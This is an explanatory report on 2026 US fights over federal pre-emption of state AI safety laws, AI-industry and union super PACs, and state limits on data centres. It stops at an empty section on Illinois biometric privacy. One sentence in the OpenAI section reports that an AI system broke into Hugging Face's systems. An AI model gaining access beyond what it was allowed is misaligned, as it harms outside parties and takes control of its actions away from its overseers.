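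Sources disagree about how the draft would affect the developer safety rules in California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could pre-empt all three, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that it would not override them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" them. Congress would write similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, because the draft defined development as anything a developer does before deployment, and much of what the three states require falls within that period.

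Under the draft, California would have gained the outside audits that its legislators had removed from SB 53, but New York would have lost its 72-hour deadline for most incidents. No state could have revived SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models while the bar lasted. DLA Piper notes that the federal duties on transparency and audits would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to act again to keep them.

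The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter". Industry was divided. NetChoice complained that the audits could expose trade secrets, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the construction magazine ENR.

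Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a further retreat to "floor preemption", under which any state law that protects people better than the federal one would survive. By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress for the term starting in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

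| Proposal | State rules it would block | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, May 2025 | Nearly all laws on AI and automated decisions | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Five-year compromise, June 2025 | Much the same, plus some common law claims | Never adopted |
| Defence bill clause, autumn 2025 | Nearly the same as the ten-year ban, according to opponents | Left out of the bill |
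| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | In force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal rules | Full text not yet published |

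The revision would leave courts or officials to decide which law protects people better. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but two different kinds of audit would be harder to rank.

### The argument for one national standard

The best case for pre-emption is that a company sometimes cannot obey two states at once. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require a company to check users' ages while others limit the personal information it may collect or keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

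This argument is stronger for consumer products than for developer safety rules, because California and New York have kept their safety rules similar enough for a developer to follow both. But other states' rules may differ more, and a company has good reason to want the question settled before those states act.

The chief economist of Schruers' association estimated in November 2025 that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this, more than 90%, is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

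Other groups asked only for a pause. The American Innovators Network, which fought New York's RAISE Act in the name of start-ups, had called on senators to support one. In January 2026 the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity and its partners asked Congress, in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), to pre-empt certain state AI laws temporarily while it wrote a lasting framework. They argued that fragmented regulation threatened national security. A pause would leave a gap if Congress never wrote the framework. The June draft avoided this problem by starting the federal duties and the bar on states at the same time.

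### Leading the Future and Build American AI

After letters were not enough in July 2025, the industry's supporters launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August. They modelled it on one the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The group says it raised $125 million in its first six months (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its network has one affiliate for Democratic candidates, another for Republicans, and a non-profit called Build American AI.

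The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and many start-ups. Most of the money thus came from individuals and an investor rather than from the companies that would have to follow a developer safety rule.

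Leading the Future says it supports candidates of either party who want a single national approach to AI, but its advertisements often discuss other issues. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates" (2026), the group copied the cryptocurrency campaign's method of talking about whatever mattered to local voters, such as immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI.

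Build American AI's social media advertisements call on Congress to pass a national standard instead of letting states write their own. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that at the group's launch its organisers planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, and that as a non-profit it does not have to name its donors. The group's founders promised to highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". The tobacco companies had put similar messages under the seals of five unions, but Build American AI had to pay for its message without a union's name on it.

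Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. This success rate is weak evidence of the group's influence, because many of the candidates had safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York that June. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him, so the difference in spending cannot explain his loss.

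Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. AI super PACs on both sides put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to an Intercept analysis of election records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The analysis itself, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributes the change of tactics to a backlash among voters of both parties. Leading the Future has said that money works better in primaries, where few voters know the candidates. Its experience in South Carolina supports both explanations. Its Republican affiliate and another super PAC together spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

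The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Which unions opposed pre-emption

On 18 June 2025, the AFL-CIO and 32 unions and union bodies asked senators to remove the ten-year ban (AFL-CIO, 2025). The signatories included six unions with members in construction: the electricians, ironworkers, sheet metal workers, boilermakers, painters and elevator constructors. The UAW and Unite Here also signed, although they were on opposite sides of the dispute over smoking in Atlantic City's casinos.

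Some large construction unions did not sign, including NABTU and the unions of labourers, operating engineers, and plumbers and pipefitters. They may have left the matter to the AFL-CIO, had no view, or preferred not to annoy companies that were hiring their members. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* describes NABTU as one of the most vocal champions of data centres.

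That November the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wrote to the House to oppose adding pre-emption to the defence bill. She wrote on behalf of all 64 of the federation's unions at the time, which had nearly 15 million members (AFL-CIO, 2025). Formally, that includes most of the building trades, but a federation's letter is weaker evidence of a member union's opinion than the union's own signature.

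No building trades union is known to have publicly supported pre-emption. One could have done so privately, and silence from NABTU would still have been useful to the industry. But the electricians' union shows that an alliance over construction need not extend to AI law. It signed the June 2025 letter opposing a moratorium on state AI laws. It later agreed with the AI companies about data centres, calling on its 900,000 members to oppose any moratorium on them, according to Hsu (2026), *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*.

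The American Federation of Teachers, the Transport Workers Union and the labour-backed group Working Partnerships USA wrote a separate letter about the defence bill, dated 3 December 2025 and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They warned that pre-emption would prevent local governments from responding to unsafe driverless vehicles, and mentioned hundreds of dockworkers' jobs lost to automation at ports.

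Nearly all the harms described in these letters happen at work. They include algorithms that set nurses' schedules, cameras in warehouses, software that fires workers, and studios that copy an actor's likeness. The letters barely mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI, the main concerns of the safety rules for AI developers. The unions were defending the states' power to regulate employers, but this also helped the safety rules, because the 2025 proposals would have blocked both.

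The June 2026 draft separated the two. It would have left states free to regulate how employers use AI, and it expressly preserved general labour and workplace protections. Under a new requirement, employers would also have had to disclose in advance when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate its share of the job losses.

The unions still refused. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. The teachers, the public employees' union AFSCME, the communications workers and SEIU all signed the Demand Progress letter, but no building trades union did.

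That letter gives the main reason for opposing even a narrow bar on state laws. If a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that gives instructions for making a biological weapon, the law should survive because it regulates a product on sale. But the developer might have to train the model differently to comply, and could argue in court that the state is regulating development. The draft favours the state, since it protects laws on "offering" AI products. Even so, an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case that could take years.

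In April 2026 the AFL-CIO, AFSCME, SEIU and others had asked Congress for national protections that states could add to (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026), so the unions did not object to federal law as such. Trahan's November revision comes close to that request. Many other groups had also made it, and the election result gave the sponsors another reason to change the bill.

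In a resolution passed at the AFL-CIO's convention in June, delegates told politicians to choose between "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits" and working people. Some of the same union leaders told reporters they did not support a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

### The Guardrails Alliance

In June 2026 some unions also joined technology workers and parents in funding the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. It started with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It is unclear how much of the money came from unions. The group spent $250,000 supporting Bores in its first contest, a small fraction of what the larger networks spent on his race.

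In October, Guardrails Alliance began opposing congressional candidates backed by the AI industry, both Democrats and Republicans (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). A related group, Guardrails Action, warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

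The alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana whom Leading the Future's affiliate was backing. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports, citing TechCrunch, that both lost. Republicans did badly almost everywhere that November, so Flint might have lost anyway. Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the alliance had supported with $300,000.

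Employees of technology firms are funding the alliance to oppose their own industry's leaders. But the campaign for stricter rules also depends on a company, Anthropic, which has given at least $40 million to Public First Action. That group is part of the Public First network, which opposes federal pre-emption. Public First spent $63 million in all, more than its rival, Leading the Future. Without Anthropic's money, the pro-regulation side would have had much less than Leading the Future. Anthropic's own position is less clear-cut than the network's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called pre-empting state rules "too blunt", yet the company supported the June draft.

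### OpenAI's position and its president's money

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2026 its executives were asking for federal safety rules. Two months earlier, the company had disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Amodei had just published an essay urging companies to restrain the most advanced systems. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company supported Obernolte and Trahan's framework and a separate Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. "Whatever we can get through," he said, according to NDTV Profit.

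Safety groups wanted more than that. On 16 September, in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. They also asked that states keep the right to set stricter ones. Bores also signed the letter.

Reuters reported OpenAI's new position alongside the Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation" because they knew what the public thought. OpenAI responded that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. Greg Brockman wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

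OpenAI and Leading the Future can both truthfully say that they want a national law. The super PAC's spokesman says it seeks a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and the framework that OpenAI supports would also limit what states can do. The super PAC's choice of candidates is harder to reconcile with support for strong national rules. It campaigned to keep Bores out of Congress, although the RAISE Act was one of the three state laws that the June draft would have made national. It also backed Republicans who campaigned against "heavy-handed" AI regulation. Legislators who hear OpenAI's lobbyists ask for audits also know about the campaign against Bores, and they may take that campaign more seriously than the lobbying, even though a company can reasonably say that its president's donations are his own business.

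The Brockmans may have reached a similar conclusion. In September The New York Times reported that they had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million, according to Reuters. The group declined to comment, and a spokesperson for Greg Brockman would not discuss his donations. By then the group had spent $27 million on the primaries, and late in the campaign it still had $34 million in cash. It says it will keep spending in the 2028 elections.

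## AI companies, construction unions and limits on data centres

Several of the largest building trades unions campaign openly alongside AI companies on data centres, unlike on pre-emption. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 300 bills to restrict data centres, including proposed bans in 11 states (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*).

### What the companies and the unions exchange

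In March 2026 NABTU (2026) announced that it would cooperate with OpenAI on training, labour standards, site safety, "policy development" and "project entitlement", which means getting permits and land-use approvals. The agreement therefore openly covers politics, though NABTU did not mention rules on how companies test or release AI models in the announcement.

OpenAI committed $1.5 million over five years to NABTU's training and recruitment programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure*. That is $300,000 a year, compared with the more than $2.5 billion that NABTU's unions and their contractors spend on training annually. The building work is worth far more to the unions. NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) names the first project under the March agreement, OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Saline Township,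 Michigan, which should employ more than 2,500 tradespeople. If each of them earned $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, union members would receive $250 million a year from the project, more than 800 times OpenAI's annual training contribution.

OpenAI also needs the workers. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that reaching 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 would take 20% more tradespeople than there are now. A training grant is therefore partly an ordinary business expense that companies might pay even if nobody opposed data centres.

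Microsoft expanded its own partnership with NABTU in April, during the federation's annual legislative conference in Washington. In *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026), the company offers free AI courses to apprentices, instructors and experienced workers. It also promises to support TradesFutures, a NABTU non-profit that prepares people for apprenticeships. Microsoft doesn't ask the unions for anything in return in the announcement.

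Google has announced larger sums. It told reporters of a $10 million grant to train electricians, although the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), says that Google's charitable arm awarded $15.75 million in early 2025. Google wanted that money to help train 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, according to its *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed*. In June 2026 the charity promised another $50 million for the skilled trades. About $20 million of this will go to the training body that the IBEW runs with electrical contractors, and the rest will help other programmes among the 14 unions and four employers' associations mentioned in Google's *Growing the next generation of American workers*.

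In return, the unions give companies a local presence and influence with Democrats. NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that companies value the unions' community engagement as well as their craft. "It's helpful to have us in the room," he said. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that in Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked council members considering an Amazon data centre for being "the adults in the room". In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row with signs asking for a yes vote, and a resident complained that they had bullied people coming into the meeting.

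Members also write to Congress. IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) describes a toolkit that helps them urge their representatives to oppose bans on data centres. In the same campaign, the union also asks data-centre owners to pay their fair share of electricity costs and provide good union jobs. Its legislative director, Erica Fein, said its principles on data centres had drawn more responses from Congress than the union had ever received.

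The oil industry made a similar alliance in 2009, when its main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, formed a labour-management committee with the building trades unions. The committee promoted oil and gas projects as a source of construction jobs, which the unions could want without sharing the oil companies' views on climate policy. The unions became prominent supporters of Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from Canada. Two transport workers' unions and the nurses' union opposed it because of its effects on the climate and public health.

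### How much of the work goes to union members

Electricians have an especially large stake in data centres because, by the IBEW's account, electrical subcontractors receive 45% to 70% of the cost of building a typical one. Data centres account for at least 50% of members' working hours at the IBEW's local in metropolitan Washington, its spokesman told Levy, compared with at least 40% in central Ohio. Data centres also create work on power plants because they need electricity. A boilermakers' local in south-western Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years is now assembling a class of more than 200.

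Estimates of data centres' share of US construction differ widely. Bloomberg Law, citing the Census Bureau, gives 2.3% of all construction spending, while Plautz gives nearly 30% of the value of all construction. The lower figure is more plausible. Private spending on data centres was $50 billion in April 2026, which would be 30% of the total only if all US construction were worth about $170 billion, far below its real size. The higher figure may describe a narrower category, such as some types of commercial building. Even if the national share is small, a local union can depend heavily on data centres because companies build so many of them in a few places.

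Nobody has a reliable count of how much data centre construction is unionised. The Associated General Contractors suggested to Levy that it is probably about a third, as in commercial construction generally. Google says that union members do most of the work on its data centres. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, the United Association (UA), says it has members on more than 90% of US projects. These figures can all be true, because the UA's figure includes any project where its members work, even if most of the other workers there are not in a union.

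Non-union contractors also want the work. The Associated Builders and Contractors fought the unions over silica dust but, like them, opposes a ban on data centres. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, reports that about one in seven of the association's members has a contract for data-centre work. The article adds that spending on data centres has risen by $16 billion since the start of 2024, while spending on other private non-residential building has fallen by $55 billion. Many contractors and workers may therefore have no other large project to move to.

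The UA's president, Mark McManus, answered criticism of unions for working with such rich companies by telling Levy that somebody else would build the data centres if his union refused. He is probably right, since most American construction workers are not in a union. But unions may still influence whether companies can build, because legislators may be unwilling to pass limits that the unions oppose.

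### Limits on data centres in the states

The table shows the main disputes over state limits in which unions took part and the outcome is known.

| State | Limit | Unions' position | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Clean energy requirements and other conditions | Opposed, even after the sponsor added tax breaks | Sponsor withdrew the bill |
| Maine | Temporary ban on new data centres | Supported a study, then withdrew when legislators added the ban | Legislature passed the bill, governor vetoed it |
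| Illinois | Standards, including a duty to supply their own energy | Opposed | Bill failed |
| Pennsylvania | Several regulatory bills | Opposed | Bills failed, but the governor tightened the rules by order |
| New York | One-year ban on new data centres | An IBEW local opposed a moratorium bill | Governor imposed a ban by order |

The best evidence that unions made a difference comes from Colorado. State senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, added tax breaks to her bill to win them over. Climate Jobs Colorado, a labour coalition that includes the AFL-CIO and the labourers' union, still objected that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in, and warned that developers might go to Wyoming and burn fossil fuels there. Kipp withdrew the bill days before the session ended in May, and told Plautz that it was "never going to get through without labor support". Her earlier concessions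 to the unions suggest that she believed this, although a sponsor whose bill has failed may want somebody to blame. She has filed the bill again for next year.

Maine's legislature passed its ban even though it had lost the unions' support, and the ban failed only because Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it. The loss of union support may have made the veto easier for her. Jason Shedlock, who leads the state's building trades council, complained that the bill had become a "partisan litmus test".

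In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker wanted to suspend tax incentives for new data centres for two years, but opponents included a large local of the operating engineers' union. Legislators ended their spring session without adopting the suspension. Unions in Virginia similarly defended a sales tax exemption for data centres. Jason Parker, president of the state's building trades council, told Plautz that the boom had brought some of the best opportunities for union workers since the mid-1990s. Ending a tax exemption would not impose a safety rule or stop companies from building, but Parker is presumably concerned that they would build somewhere cheaper.

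Unions have been more willing to accept conditions on benefits for data centres than conditions on building them. The IBEW has given early support to a California bill that would offer faster permits to data centres that meet environmental and labour standards. In New Jersey, the carpenters' union lobbied for a bill that makes tax breaks depend on wages or other labour terms, and legislators moved it quickly. The building trades also helped draft a bill by US senator Chris Van Hollen that would give data centres incentives to provide their own power, which the Illinois standards that unions opposed would have required.

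Officials in some states have also proposed labour terms for data centres. A Michigan bill would deny data centres special electricity rates unless they pay prevailing wages (the usual local rate for a trade), train apprentices and build under a labour agreement, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, worked with union leaders to write proposed standards that include training plans, prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs per project. Union officials in these states have used public opposition to data centres to get better terms from the companies they defend.

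Unions had less success against limits that governors could impose without legislators. Alan Marzullo, who leads an IBEW local in New York, opposed a moratorium bill that he said would send union jobs to other states, and preferred stronger labour standards. In July Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on new data centres by executive order. Texas' Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted the industry for years but halted new approvals in August until the state completed an audit. Shapiro tightened Pennsylvania's rules by executive order the same month, according to Nichols.

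In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres or related facilities, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). One measure in Ohio banned construction, and one in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium. The construction unions had campaigned against bans in both states. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) had blamed special interest groups for a "misinformation campaign" and asked for sensible regulation instead of bans. But opposition was too broad for such a campaign to explain fully. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community.

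### The American Infrastructure Alliance

In late September, before those votes, AI companies, investors and unions launched the American Infrastructure Alliance to prevent bans in future legislative sessions. Its backers include Blackstone, OpenAI, SoftBank and QTS, a data-centre operator that Blackstone owns. The union members include the IBEW, the UA, the Iron Workers, the sheet metal workers and the insulators. The alliance chose seven states for its first campaigns: Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. By October it had 20 member organisations, according to Indiana Public Media's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails*.

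Both Nichols and Indiana Public Media describe the alliance as a multimillion-dollar effort, but neither gives an exact budget or shows how much the companies and the unions each contribute. The unions are plainly independent, so the alliance is not a front group like those tobacco companies set up. But if the companies supply most of the money, they will probably have more say over its advertising than its list of members suggests.

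The alliance supports three standards: large energy users should pay their own electricity costs, new projects should have clear environmental rules, and companies should make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits. These are real concessions if states write them into law with penalties. They also suit the companies, which most want to avoid being blocked from building. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) describes the alliance's first job as stopping states from blocking data centres. A company that expects to earn a great deal from a new campus can afford a higher electricity bill, but it would earn nothing from the campus if a state blocked it.

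Polling probably influenced this approach. In the alliance's August survey in Indiana, 19% of residents supported building new data centres and nearly three-quarters opposed it. Support rose to 44%, still short of a majority, when the survey described the alliance's standards. In Ohio, the alliance found that opinion of data centres turned favourable once companies promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports a similar result on statewide moratoriums. These polls measure reactions to appealing promises that respondents have no reason to doubt, but people facing a real project may not believe them.

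Kokomo, Indiana, is an early test for the alliance, whose member Digital Realty has proposed a 476-acre campus there. Mayor Tyler Moore set five conditions for data centres, including the alliance's standards, and promised local union labour and no tax reductions. Mike Young of the IBEW's Kokomo local called moratoriums "a delay tactic, not a strategy" in a newspaper article supporting Moore. Indiana Public Media sees the alliance's influence in this. But Moore published his conditions in August, a month before the alliance began its work with officials, so he may have reached them independently. Many residents spoke against the project at public meetings, and local Democrats are using the issue against him.

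By August at least 24 Indiana counties had passed moratoriums on data centres and three had banned them. The alliance's spokesman, Graham Newhall, said it was not trying to sway the November election. Much of its work will come in the 2027 sessions.

Companies have also formed groups without unions. The AI Infrastructure Coalition includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, ExxonMobil and several electricity companies, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies*. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, an independent, and former Republican congressman Garret Graves lead it. The coalition promises American jobs, supports President Trump's plan for AI and resists closer scrutiny of the industry. QTS and Digital Realty belong to both this coalition and the newer alliance, where union presidents can make the case for jobs on behalf of the people who would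 do the work. Build American AI runs a separate campaign for data centres, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

### Temporary work and permanent jobs

Critics object that most of the jobs end when construction does, and figures from the alliance's own members support them. SoftBank's energy company will build a campus for OpenAI in Ohio. OpenAI expects it to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). OpenAI says that the campus has an agreement with NABTU.

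Shedlock dislikes hearing politicians dismiss data-centre construction work as temporary, because "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs". An electrician who spends two years on one data centre and two on the next has steady work. If each of the 35,000 construction jobs in Ohio lasted two years, they would provide 70,000 years of work, compared with 25,000 for 2,500 permanent staff over OpenAI's ten-year lease.

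Towns and construction unions benefit differently from data centres. Union electricians can move to the next site when construction ends, but the town keeps the building, its demand for water and electricity, and a much smaller staff. The town's benefit therefore depends more on taxes and utility bills than on the number of construction jobs. In Kokomo, the mayor expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax when the campus is complete in 2033. A town that gave up most of the tax revenue from a data centre to attract it would be in a weaker position.

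Unions also object so strongly to a pause partly because the work is temporary. A one-year moratorium would hardly affect the permanent staff of an existing data centre, but it could remove a construction worker's next job. A local that has just doubled its intake of apprentices would have nowhere to place them.

### The Sanders bill and AI safety

Most state limits on data centres concern electricity, water, noise or taxes. The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, with a House companion from Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also concerns AI itself. It would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to his Senate office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

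The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction and upgrades at sites where companies develop or run AI models at scale, and at sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very dense racks of computers. Work could not "commence or proceed", so electricians and others already working on these sites would have to stop as soon as the bill became law.

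Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws meeting certain conditions and expressly ended the halt. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release to ensure they were safe and did not threaten "the future of humanity". Congress would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and ensure that the wealth AI creates is shared. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and affected communities could reject them. Companies would have to use union labour agreements, pay prevailing wages and train apprentices.

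Federal approval of AI products would be stricter than any of the developer safety rules in California or New York. Even SB 1047 would have left developers to judge whether a model was safe to release. The halt would give AI companies a strong reason to accept federal approval, since they could not expand their computing capacity without it. If the bill fails, Congress can still pass safety rules, but companies can keep building while opposing those rules.

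A halt would slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power, which developers need to train and run models. It would not stop development, because companies could keep training models in existing data centres and look for ways to use their computers more efficiently. They might also build abroad, which is why the bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The halt would end only when Congress had dealt with electricity, climate, jobs and wealth as well as safety, so a company that met a high safety standard would still have to wait for Congress to deal with the other issues.

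The construction unions' public objections are about jobs. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke in favour of a national moratorium on data centres. In a letter to Pallone, McManus (2026) accused him of pandering to "extreme activists" and mentioned that the UA had more than 1,000 members in Pallone's district and 12,000 in New Jersey. McManus also agreed that "meaningful guardrails" on both AI and data centres were necessary, and nothing in the letter suggests that he opposes safety testing. Defeating the moratorium would still remove one way of slowing AI.

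The bill would make construction workers bear a large part of the cost of a dispute about software. They would lose pay immediately, while AI companies could go on selling their existing products. The promised union labour agreements do little to change this because they apply only to projects built after the halt. The bill neither lets current projects finish nor pays workers during the halt, either of which could have reduced the conflict.

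The unions probably did not decide the bill's fate, because it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) describes the sponsors as two high-profile progressives, and most of their party had not adopted the idea. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, so union pressure on people like Pallone could matter more. President Trump, who strongly supports data centres, could still veto the bill.

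### How the unions disagree

The IBEW's May 2026 memo against bans put it at odds with National Nurses United, which has formally endorsed the Sanders bill. Jamie Brown, the nurses' union's co-president, told reporters that hospitals were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing, replace nurses' judgement and monitor staff. Brown also called the spread of data centres a public health and environmental crisis. AI is already changing how her members work, and they will not get construction jobs from the data centres.

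Other unions' support for a moratorium is less clear than their appearances with Sanders suggest. About half a dozen union leaders stood with him in April when he called for one, but only those from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported slowing construction. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, wants rules in place before employers use AI to monitor or displace workers, but her union had not formally endorsed the bill by mid-June.

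Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, was also at the event. She later said that her union did not support a moratorium and was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", although an affiliate representing university professors had endorsed one. Deference to construction unions in the same federation is a simpler explanation for her caution than the AI training academy that the teachers' union runs with OpenAI and Microsoft. That partnership did not stop the union from publicly rejecting the Great American AI Act, which OpenAI supported.

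The AFL-CIO tried to satisfy both groups at its June convention. Delegates demanded that union workers build data centres and that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs. They also called for limits on AI in the workplace. AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), the convention's resolution on jobs, supports NABTU's apprenticeships and warns that AI must not make jobs worse. Delegates also wanted employers to bargain over new technology, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Nurses and electricians can both vote for this programme, but it leaves open what the federation should do if companies refuse to accept limits on AI. Nelson said the programme fell short.

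Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, gave Axios a reason other than construction jobs for opposing a moratorium. She argued that hospitals and universities will need data centres too, and that companies can build them responsibly. A resolution before Washington State's labour council, WSLC (2026), similarly stated that workers should not have to choose between economic opportunity and the careful use of public resources.

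Public employees have a different interest from construction workers. AFSCME, a large public-sector union, adopted a resolution on data centres at its August convention, according to its *30 convention resolutions passed on Aug. 20-21*. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) warns that data centres use huge amounts of water and that water utilities and local governments will have to invest heavily to supply them. Some AFSCME members run those services, so they may face the extra demand without sharing in the construction work.

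Todd Vachon, who studies labour at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the dispute is more direct than earlier arguments among unions over climate change because "the actual technology is the threat". A pipeline could divide construction workers from environmentalists, but it did not threaten the jobs of the nurses who opposed it.

Construction unions could use their position to help other workers. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* argues that public hostility to AI puts them in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profit-sharing. OpenAI needs more tradespeople than now exist, which supports that view. So far, though, the agreements that OpenAI and Microsoft have announced with NABTU cover data centre construction and worker training, but include no protection from AI for nurses or teachers.

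## Illinois construction unions and the biometric privacy law

Construction unions in Illinois have defended building projects and also asked legislators to loosen the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which controls what companies may do with people's faces, fingerprints and voices. The law limits how companies train and run AI systems that recognise people, though it isn't a developer safety rule. The unions argue that it pushes data centres, and work for union members, into neighbouring states.

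### What the privacy law requires

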